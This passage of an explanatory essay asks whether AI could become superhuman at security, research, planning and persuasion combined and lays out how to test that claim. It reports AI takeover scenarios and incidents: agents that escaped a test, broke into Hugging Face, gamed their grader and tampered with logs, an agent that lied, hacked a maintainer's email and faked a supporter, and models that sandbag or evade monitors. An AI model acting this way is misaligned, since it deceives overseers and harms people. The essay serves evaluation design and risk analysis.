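| Correlation between abilities | Chance of all four | Chance of the fourth, given the other three |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 6% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 20% | 80% |
| 1 (they move as one) | 50% | 100% |

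The top row is 0.5⁴. In the bottom row, the system is superhuman in all four areas or in none. The middle row assumes that the abilities jointly follow a bell curve. Each ability is then the sum of a shared part and an equally variable part of its own, and the system is superhuman in an area if the sum is above zero. It is superhuman in all four areas if minus the shared part is smaller than all four separate parts. These five quantities are independent and have the same distribution, so each is equally likely to be the smallest, and the chance is one in five.

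The common factor in benchmark scores is a reason to expect some positive correlation between the areas, though perhaps a weak one among the best systems. Someone who accepts the even odds for each area should therefore probably give the joint claim a probability between 6 and 20 per cent, unless they have a specific reason to think progress in one area brings progress in the others.

Competition between developers makes it even easier to confuse separate systems with a single one. Suppose three companies each have a system with a 50 per cent chance of beating the experts in each area, and all these outcomes are independent. There is a 59 per cent chance that each area has at least one system that beats the experts, but only an 18 per cent chance that at least one system beats them in all four.

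### Can a strong ability make up for a weak one?

A system could pass a separate test in each of the four areas and still be bad at combining its abilities. For example, it might be very persuasive when told to persuade, but keep trying exploits during a cyberattack even when a friendly message would work better.

A weak ability matters more when a project needs every ability than when any one of them is enough. Suppose a system succeeds 90 per cent of the time at the security part of a project, 90 per cent at research, 50 per cent at planning and 30 per cent at persuasion, and that these chances are independent. If the project needs all four parts to succeed, the system completes it about 12 per cent of the time (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.3 ≈ 0.12). Perfect security skills would raise that only to 13.5 per cent, while doubling the success rate at persuasion would raise it to 24 per cent. If success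 at any one part is enough, the system completes the project more than 99 per cent of the time.

Real tasks have parts of both kinds. An intruder who wants a password can exploit a flaw or trick an employee, so security and persuasion skills can substitute for each other. Planning is harder to replace, because the system needs it to decide which of its other abilities to use and when. The calculation also leaves out the side effects of failure. For example, a clumsy lie could alert the security team to an attack that would otherwise have worked.

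Bostrom thought that one superpower could yield others, which would make a weak ability only a temporary problem. A system that was good at hacking but poor at persuasion could steal money and hire people to persuade others. One that was outstanding at AI research could train a more persuasive successor. The second route is more powerful because it could improve every ability, but training needs feedback, which can be slow to collect for persuasion. Measuring how people react to months of advice takes months, while a program can check a proof in seconds.

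The number of copies also matters. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the effective supply of computing, which accounts for better chips, more spending and more efficient algorithms, has been growing about tenfold a year. If that continued for a decade, developers could run about 10 billion copies for every one they can run today. In the example above, where a project has a 12 per cent chance of success, 20 independent attempts would have a more than 90 per cent chance of producing at least one success. Testing a single copy would not show this. But copies of one model tend to share its weaknesses, so their attempts aren't independent. Extra copies of KataGo, for example, would also have lost to the ring trick.

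More copies also don't remove limits outside the system. A system could design a weapon in an afternoon and still need a factory, raw materials and months of construction. Genewein and colleagues stress that even a superintelligence would not be omnipotent, and that intellectual tasks that still require humans could become bottlenecks. They also note that as AI gets cheaper, both attackers and defenders use more of it. A system that could outwit any unaided security team might therefore make little progress against a team that runs a similar system.

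In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society while people continued to direct their use. They reject the picture of AI as something like a separate species that acts with great autonomy. On this view, the important question about combined abilities is what people will allow a system to do with them. That is a good reason not to treat a test result as a forecast, but a weaker one when a system obtains access that nobody gave it.

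### Christiano's Hinton Lectures

In his Hinton Lectures, given in Toronto from 9 to 11 November 2026, Paul Christiano described in detail how such abilities might combine. Christiano founded the Alignment Research Center, helped invent the technique of training chatbots on people's ratings of their answers, and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, but he spoke only for himself. He thinks there is a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. By a takeover he means that AI systems pursuing their own goals would decide what happens on Earth, and that anyone who tried to stop them would be as ineffective as one person trying to stop the US military.

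His argument for how AI could gain such power starts with research. He believes that AI produced more progress in mathematics in October 2026 than the previous decade had, and he asks what would happen if machine learning went the same way. According to BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026), he accepts that machine learning is messier than mathematics and more dependent on computing power, but it also attracts much more money and attention. If AI speeds up the research that improves AI, each advance could speed up the next. Judging by progress since 2018, he thinks that in four years the world could have billions of systems that outperform the best humans at everything and think far faster.

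The other abilities matter once such systems exist. Christiano expects them to have advantages in hacking, politics and persuasion, controlling drones and robots, and designing weapons. People would have to cooperate to shut the systems down, and the systems could prevent that cooperation. *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026) reports Christiano's view that a system could recruit human allies, set people with conflicting goals against each other, and hide who was responsible for a crisis. An ordinary person might not know whether to blame the AI, a technology company or the government.

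This scenario requires less persuasive skill than the experiments with debaters did. To delay a shutdown, a system would only have to keep people too unsure to act together, not change their convictions. Moderate skill at persuasion might therefore be enough if the system's other abilities were strong. But the tactic could backfire, because a frightened government might disconnect far more computers than one that understood the problem.

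Christiano's estimates of the risk from AI have risen quickly. In September, he put the chance of a catastrophic loss of control at 4 per cent within a year and 15 per cent within three, according to Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026). Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, reports that by mid-November he considered the risk of takeover in the next year closer to 10 per cent than to 1 per cent. He also saw perhaps a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if the industry does not slow down. He has no mathematical model for these numbers and calls any such figure a subjective opinion.

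Two developments had changed his mind: the recent results in mathematics and computer science, and data from Anthropic and METR that he considered consistent with a rough doubling in the pace of AI progress over 6 to 12 months. Anthropic itself found no sustained doubling. Neither development involved comparing AI with human persuaders or strategists, so his forecast depends heavily on assuming that better AI research will produce the other abilities. He defends a version of that assumption in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. In Patel's summary (2026, *Paul Christiano*), even a system trained entirely inside a data centre could have abilities that leave humans very little chance of competing with it.

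That could be true even if the system were poor at some human skills, as long as it had the decisive ones. But there are no real voters, generals or shop customers in a data centre, and success against simulated people has been a poor guide to success with real ones. Christiano did cite some evidence of improvement outside mathematics. On the Center for AI Safety's benchmark of freelance work, the share of jobs that AI completed acceptably had risen from under 2 per cent to about 40 per cent in a year.

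Nobody seems to have published a full rebuttal of the lectures. The most useful reply comes from a sympathiser, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*. He says the disputed step is the one from a contained incident to one that escalates. A model with a very hard task might take control of the program that grades it, then compromise the whole company so nobody can undo this, and then extend its control to protect what it has gained. Mowshowitz thinks this is plausible, but he lists several ways it could end early. The model might stop once it has its reward, decide that going further is too risky, or be noticed while people can still reverse the damage.

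Most of these exits depend on the system's goals. Only the last depends on its abilities, since a system that plans and deceives well is harder to notice in time. The reply therefore leaves open whether a system could combine its abilities well enough to take over if it tried. In *AI #194*, Mowshowitz also writes that people have shifted their expectations too far towards upheaval in 2027, and that readers should also be prepared for life to be mostly normal in 2029.

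### Evidence from real incidents

The most important case so far was in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during a security test. Two METR employees and a Redwood Research researcher spent a total of six days at OpenAI investigating it. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes an attack that lasted several days. The agents coordinated it on an unauthorised message board, which about 1,200 agents used from separate sandboxes, or isolated computing environments. According to Greenblatt's (2026) summary, they found a way to cheat on the test within four hours, then worked together for days to get the scoring program to accept it, and tried to tamper with logs.

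The agents thus combined hacking with a joint research project and some planning, though nobody had asked them to combine these. In Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the investigators calls the attack a major warning shot. Christiano thinks it went almost the same way an attempted takeover would, because the agents ended up in control of the computers that ran their own test. He thinks it differed mainly in that the agents did not treat humans as obstacles to overcome and had no ambition to take over completely.

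The incident is much weaker evidence that the agents were superhuman, because a thousand fairly skilled agents may achieve what one could not. They mainly deceived a scoring program, and that is a different skill from persuading a person. *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior reasoning* includes the reasoning of one agent that declined to take part because it considered another agent's actions malicious. Large numbers of copies may therefore be harder to organise for a harmful purpose than one would expect from their number, although this one refusal did not stop the attack.

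A test by the UK AI Security Institute included the element that Christiano found missing at Hugging Face. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) relays Christiano's account of a Claude agent that posted malicious code on GitHub, a site where programmers share software, to complete a task. When the software's maintainer stood in its way, the agent lied about what it had done, hacked the maintainer's email, and created a second agent that posed as a user and argued that the change was reasonable.

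In this case, the agent combined hacking, deception and social pressure in a single effort. It also had two routes to its goal, since access to the maintainer's email might help even if the maintainer wasn't fooled. But Field doesn't mention in the article whether the maintainer accepted the code, so it isn't clear that the persuasion worked. Inventing a supporter is also an old trick that needs no superhuman skill. Linch names Henry Kissinger and Zhou Enlai as examples of the best human diplomats, and nothing the agent did comes close to that standard.

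Christiano described the harm from such incidents as very small in scale, according to BetaKit's *Pioneering safety researcher Paul Christiano unpacks AI’s “dangerous moment”*. He expects irreversible harm to become possible if developers train much more powerful systems on a broader range of tasks. The incidents are good evidence that AI agents can already combine several abilities on their own initiative, but we can't tell from them how often such attempts succeed, because failed attempts may never become public.

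## How could the whole claim be tested?

Nobody has compared one AI system with leading experts in all four areas, but researchers have tried most parts of such a test separately. Experimenters have paid champion debaters to compete with AI, AISI has built networks for models to attack, and Metaculus asks professionals and bots to forecast the same events. A test of the whole claim would combine these methods. Testers would have to set the rules before seeing the results, because otherwise they could choose rules that give the answer they want.

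### Putting the claim in writing

The testers should start by publishing the exact claim, such as "Model X, in harness Y and for at most $20,000 a task, wins more than 60 per cent of blind comparisons with named expert teams in each of the four areas." *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposal for clearer reporting of AI tests, cites PREP-Eval, a protocol for registering AI evaluations in advance.

The 60 per cent threshold sets the required margin over the experts. A system exactly as good as the experts would win half of the comparisons (counting a tie as half a win), while one at 60 per cent wins three for every two it loses. Counting wins avoids the need for a common scale across areas as different as security and persuasion, since a judge only has to decide which of two pieces of work is better. The disadvantage is that a narrow win counts as much as an overwhelming one.

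### Choosing the tasks

The testers then list the kinds of task in each area. The list will always be open to dispute, so they should ask both believers and sceptics to comment on it before the test. It might look like this:

| Area | Kinds of task | Expert teams | What decides the winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer security | Finding flaws; writing exploits; attacking a defended network; defending one | Winners of major hacking contests; experienced attack and response teams | Whether the attack works; the damage, including legitimate users locked out |
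| Research and development | Proving open claims; engineering; designing experiments; choosing questions | Leading researchers in each task's field | Proof-checking programs; repeat experiments; blind ranking |
| Planning | Running a business for months; forecasting the effects of decisions; negotiating; war games | Successful managers, forecasting teams and strategists | Profit; later events; games won |
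| Persuasion | Getting attention; single conversations in text and speech; advising someone for months; raising money | Top canvassers, fundraisers and negotiators | What listeners do months later, compared with a control group |

After the company has frozen the model, people outside the company should write several times as many tasks as the test needs. They should then draw tasks at random from each kind, so that no one can choose the ones that suit the system or are easiest to score, and use each task only once. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) also recommends checking whether a model can reproduce details of a task before solving it, which would suggest that it has seen the answer.

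### Preparing the system and the experts

The developer should build the harness, because a capability claim needs the strongest setup that a capable user would reasonably choose, as OpenAI recommends. Trying to get a model to show its full ability is called elicitation. The developer should use one harness for all four areas and freeze it before the draw.

The budget needs a limit because results often improve with spending. In one AISI test of simulated cyberattacks, raising the limit from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the small pieces of text a model processes) improved performance by up to 59 per cent, and performance was still rising at the higher limit. A failure at one budget doesn't rule out success at a larger one. Setting the limit near what the experts cost would at least make the comparison useful to someone choosing between them and the AI.

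The testers should choose the expert teams by their records and name them in advance. If they picked the best human result after each task, luck would favour the humans. Each team should have the same software and information as the system, a large prize for winning, and as much time as its members would normally take. The teams could use other AI tools if the written claim allows it, but not the system under test. *STREAM (ChemBio)* asks developers to report any important differences between the human test and the AI test, and the testers should do the same here.

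The number of teams matters as well as their quality. Results from the same team tend to be alike, so 11 tasks by one team provide less information than 11 tasks by different teams. The standard correction divides the number of tasks by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of tasks per team and ρ is the correlation between one team's results. If ten teams do 11 tasks each and ρ is 0.2, the 110 tasks give about as much information as 37 independent ones. If 55 teams do two each, they give about as much as 92. Using more teams therefore makes the test more precise, but it also makes the comparison group slightly easier to beat, because the fifty-fifth best team in the world is weaker than the tenth.

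### Cheating, scoring and opponents

The rules must specify which methods are allowed and how to count a run that uses a disallowed one. METR's first estimate of GPT-5.4's time horizon was about 13 hours, according to OpenAI, but it fell to about 6 once reviewers disqualified the successes that came from exploiting the tasks. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the choice of how to count such runs changed the estimate more than twentyfold. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* reports that discarding the suspect runs didn't help, because they included attempts at some of METR's most informative tasks. The simplest rule is that any human or AI that uses a disallowed method loses the comparison.

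Judges should not know which entry came from the AI. Testers can help hide this by putting both entries in the same format and delaying the faster one. They should also ask the judges to guess which entry is the AI's. If the guesses are right far more than half the time, the judges could tell the entries apart, and their general opinions of AI may have affected the scores.

Before the scored contests in security, planning and persuasion, paid opponents should have about a month to look for weaknesses in the system. A search like this would have exposed the trouble that KataGo, a Go program, had with rings of stones. The developer shouldn't retrain the model during that month, though the system could keep notes on its opponents, as a human expert would. To keep the contest fair, the opponents should also study the human experts' past work for habits they can exploit.

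Finally, some tasks should need several abilities at once. For example, a system and a human team might each get a month to obtain a document from a mock company with working defences and real staff who have agreed to take part. Each would have a budget that runs out if they plan badly. The testers should report these results separately, since the claim as written doesn't cover combined tasks.

### Passing all four tests

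The system should pass only if its win rate is significantly above 60 per cent in every area. Statisticians call this an intersection-union test. Each area can use the usual 5 per cent significance level with no correction, as *The impact of allocation bias on test decisions in clinical trials* explains for medical trials.

Each test can use a 5 per cent threshold because the system must pass all four. A much stricter threshold would be needed if any one win were enough, as when someone makes 20 comparisons and announces whichever succeeds. If the claim is false, the system falls short of the margin in at least one area, say planning. To pass overall, it would have to pass the planning test by luck, which happens at most 5 per cent of the time. Having to pass three more tests can only lower that chance. For a system exactly on the margin in all four areas, the chance of passing is about 0.05⁴,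 or six in a million.

The cost of this protection is that a system that really is superhuman can easily fail. A test's power is its chance of detecting a true advantage. With 80 per cent power in each area, the chance of passing four independent tests is

0.8⁴ ≈ 0.41

The system needs about a 95 per cent chance of passing each test to have an 80 per cent chance of passing all four (0.8^(1/4) ≈ 0.946). Drug trials face the same problem when regulators require a treatment to show an effect on more than one measure, as they do for some disorders, including migraine and Alzheimer's disease. *Blinded versus unblinded estimation of a correlation coefficient* reports that power falls from 80 to 64 per cent with two independent measures. In an example from *Which endpoints should be applied in interventional trials?*, requiring two effects instead of one raises the number of patients per group from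 64 to 83.

In a drug trial, the same patients supply all the measures, so joint power also depends on how strongly those measures are correlated. *Power analysis for cluster randomized trials with continuous coprimary endpoints* includes that correlation in its calculation. The four-area test would use different tasks and experts in each area, so the errors would be nearly independent even if the abilities were correlated, and the figure of 41 per cent is therefore about right.

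The number of tasks needed depends mostly on how far the system exceeds the margin. These approximate figures assume independent comparisons:

| True win rate in every area | Tasks per area for 80% power in one area | Tasks per area for 80% power in all four together |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 150 | 250 |
| 75% | 70 | 110 |
| 80% | 40 | 60 |

At a true win rate of 75 per cent, the whole test would need about 440 tasks. A system could still do well on average within an area despite a serious weakness, such as being excellent at attack but useless at defence. The testers could require a separate pass for each of the 16 kinds of task in the list above, but that would take about 2,300 tasks at the same true win rate. Publishing the result for each kind would require fewer tasks and still let readers see where the system did badly.

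Developers could also keep trying until a system passed by chance. If ten systems were each exactly on the margin in one area and far above it in the other three, each would have a 5 per cent chance of passing, and the chance that at least one passed would be about 40 per cent (1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40). The testers should therefore announce every attempt in advance, publish every failure, and require any system that passes to pass again on new tasks.

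### The "Kardashev-style" alternative

Chojecki (2025) proposes a similar rule for superintelligence in *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI*. He sorts tasks into families and compares the system with teams of experts under identical conditions. For each family, he divides the system's average lead by the standard error of that average, which measures how uncertain it is. The result must reach a threshold that the testers publish beforehand, such as 2, in at least 95 per cent of families.

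Setting thresholds in advance and using expert teams are good features, but the rule measures how certain the lead is rather than how large it is. Suppose scores run from 0 to 1 and the system's lead varies from task to task with a standard deviation of 0.2. With 25 tasks, an average lead of 0.08 is enough to pass. With 2,500 tasks, 0.008 is enough, a difference too small to notice in practice. A minimum win rate avoids this problem because adding tasks makes the estimate more precise without lowering the win rate needed to pass.

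The 95 per cent rule has a different weakness, which is that a system tested on 20 families could fail one, such as persuasion, and still pass overall. Chojecki also requires the system to pass in every family, which, as he acknowledges, makes the 95 per cent rule redundant. This stricter requirement would be very hard to pass, even for a system that met the standard in every family. If the 20 tests were independent and each had 80 per cent power, such a system would have about a 1 per cent chance of passing them all.

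He also requires the system to be low-cost, to keep improving itself, and to keep finding new tools for itself. These conditions suit his purpose of defining a level of autonomy. They are too strict for the four-area claim, since a system could outperform every expert without being able to improve itself.

### Judging work that the judges can't follow

A judge who is worse at a task than both contestants may not recognise the better answer. This problem is smallest when an answer is easier to check than to produce. Judges can have a computer check a formal proof, try running a program, or wait to see whether a forecast was right. Research taste and strategy have no such check, and even the official answers in Anthropic's TASTE benchmark may be partly a matter of opinion, as Zvi points out.

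Unreliable judges can make a superhuman system look ordinary. If a system's work is better in 80 per cent of comparisons, but judges recognise the better work only 65 per cent of the time, the system will win 59 per cent of the verdicts (0.8 × 0.65 + 0.2 × 0.35 = 0.59) and miss the 60 per cent threshold. Taking the majority vote of five such judges would raise the system's win rate to about 66 per cent if their mistakes were independent. But if they all prefer confident prose, adding more judges won't correct that shared bias.

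The best way to test research taste is probably to wait for results. A funder could collect proposals from the system and from leading scientists, give them to laboratories that don't know their origin, and compare the results after two years. The model would be obsolete by then, but the testers would know whether a model of its generation had good taste. To test strategy, they could run many businesses or simulated campaigns from the same starting point, though these would leave out much of what real strategists face.

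Judges could also read each side's criticism of the other's work before deciding. This helps when a mistake is easy to see once somebody points it out, but it also favours whichever side argues better.

### Models that behave differently during a test

Some models can detect when they are being tested, and a model that predicts unwelcome consequences from a high score might deliberately do badly, which researchers call sandbagging. Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI systems, tested GPT-5.5 in a situation where high scores might lead its developers to remove its knowledge or block its release. According to OpenAI, the model still answered correctly. But its written reasoning showed at least moderate signs of test awareness in 52 per cent of those runs, compared with none of the runs without the threat.

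The problem seems to be growing. OpenAI reported in November 2026 that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of such awareness than GPT-6 Astra. Zvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* notes that it was also better in some tests at evading monitors that read its reasoning. Reading a model's reasoning will therefore become a less reliable way to tell whether it is holding back.

A capable system can fail a test deliberately, which is called sandbagging, so a pass under strict rules against cheating is more trustworthy than a failure. To check a failure, testers can vary the apparent stakes, compare the model's results with its work for ordinary users, and look for odd patterns such as failing easy tasks while solving hard ones. They can also briefly train a copy of the model on similar tasks. A sudden large improvement would suggest that the model already had the ability.

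### Danger, ethics and cost

Some of the most informative tests would be too harmful to run, such as letting an AI attack a working power grid or talk people out of their savings. Testers can use isolated copies of real networks and small sums of money instead, but the written claim should then cover only what they tested. Isolation can also fail, as it did when OpenAI's agents escaped a security test and broke into Hugging Face. If a human comparison isn't feasible, *STREAM (ChemBio)* asks developers to explain why and to justify what they use instead.

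The experts' time may be harder to find than the money for the test. If each of the 440 tasks took a team of three experts 40 hours each, the test would need about 53,000 hours of their time, which would cost about $8 million at $150 an hour. Months-long business trials, judges and computing would add to the cost. But Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building the capacity to evaluate AI, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026).

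Testers can avoid much of this work by starting with the area where the system is most likely to fail. The claim covers all four areas, so a clear failure in any one of them refutes it. For the systems of late 2026, planning would be a sensible first choice.

### Who could run it?

Government institutes don't depend on AI companies for income, and they can handle dangerous tests. AISI has already built many of the security tasks, but it relies on the companies' cooperation. When it tested the safeguards on GPT-5.5 in April 2026, it found a way around them in six hours, and OpenAI then changed them. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that AISI couldn't properly check the final version, and that companies have no obligation to listen to such evaluators. A test of the four-area claim would need a guarantee that the tested model is the one the company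 describes.

Outside evaluators who work inside the companies could provide that guarantee. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that METR had started to receive employee-level access. Six METR staff have company hardware, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR may question in public.

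OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, also promised "employee-like access" in September, but the agreements that the company announced with four organisations on 16 November offer less. Zvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* sets out most of the terms. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* each describe the terms of their own organisation's agreement.

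| Evaluator | Company | What it examines | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Anthropic | Risks from models, incidents and company practices | No customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture |
| SecureBio | Anthropic | The chemical and biological part of a risk report | Needs approval to publish |
| METR | OpenAI | Unwanted behaviour in OpenAI's largest training run of its kind | Narrower than METR's own proposal |
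| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Whether models could covertly work against their developers | Four months; restricted contact with staff |
| Transluce | OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's tests of model behaviour | Six weeks; can't publish results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire | OpenAI | Models' inner workings during training | Mainly serves OpenAI's own researchers |

None of the four has access to OpenAI's internal messages, as Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such arrangements and that it expects to deepen them. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI has a say in who takes part and whom they may talk to. (The magazine's publisher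 has sued OpenAI.)

These limits matter a great deal for judging whether a company is safe, but less for testing the four-area claim. To test the claim, evaluators mainly need a model that stays unchanged during testing, a large computing budget, access to training data to check for leaked answers, and the right to publish disappointing results. METR's arrangement with Anthropic comes closest to meeting these needs. But none of the projects in the table aims to compare a model with leading human experts in the four areas, so that comparison would need a new agreement.

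A panel of experts could also judge the claim. In October 2025, OpenAI (2025) announced that an independent panel would have to verify any declaration by the company that it had built AGI. OpenAI was to share revenue with Microsoft until the panel agreed, so OpenAI had a financial reason to make the declaration and Microsoft had one to resist it. The announcement didn't say who would sit on the panel or what evidence it would need.

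The panel seems never to have had anything to judge. In April 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that the payments would continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to a total cap. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, concludes that the AGI clause is no longer in effect and shows how unclear the term "AGI" was. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. But The Information reported in 2024 that OpenAI and Microsoft had tied it to about $100 billion in profits, so a panel asked to verify AGI could have argued for months about what the term meant.

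None of these bodies is well placed to run the whole test, but they could divide the work. A government institute could register the claim and draw the tasks, embedded evaluators could run the system, and a panel of judges could score the results. Anthropic says evaluators shouldn't hold shares in the company they evaluate, and that rule should cover all three groups.

### Which results would refute the claim?

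A system can fail the test without refuting the claim. Suppose the planning test has 100 independent comparisons. A system whose true win rate is 60 per cent will win 69 or more only about 4 per cent of the time, so 69 wins are enough to pass. It will win 51 or fewer about as rarely, so a result that low is good evidence that the system falls short of the margin. A result from 52 to 68 is inconclusive, and the testers would need more tasks.

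A clear failure in any one area refutes the whole claim for that system. An easy trick that opponents can repeat also refutes it if the trick brings the system's win rate clearly below the margin and the written claim covers opponents who have had time to prepare. If the experts win when they get a week but not when they get a day, that refutes only a claim about a week's work.

These refutations all assume that the system was trying and had a fair budget. They also apply to one system at one time, and a successor might pass a few months later. The claim that some AI system will "soon" be superhuman in all four areas needs a deadline before any result can refute it. With a deadline of the end of 2028, for example, the claim would fail if each of the strongest systems available on that date had taken the test and clearly fallen short in at least one area.
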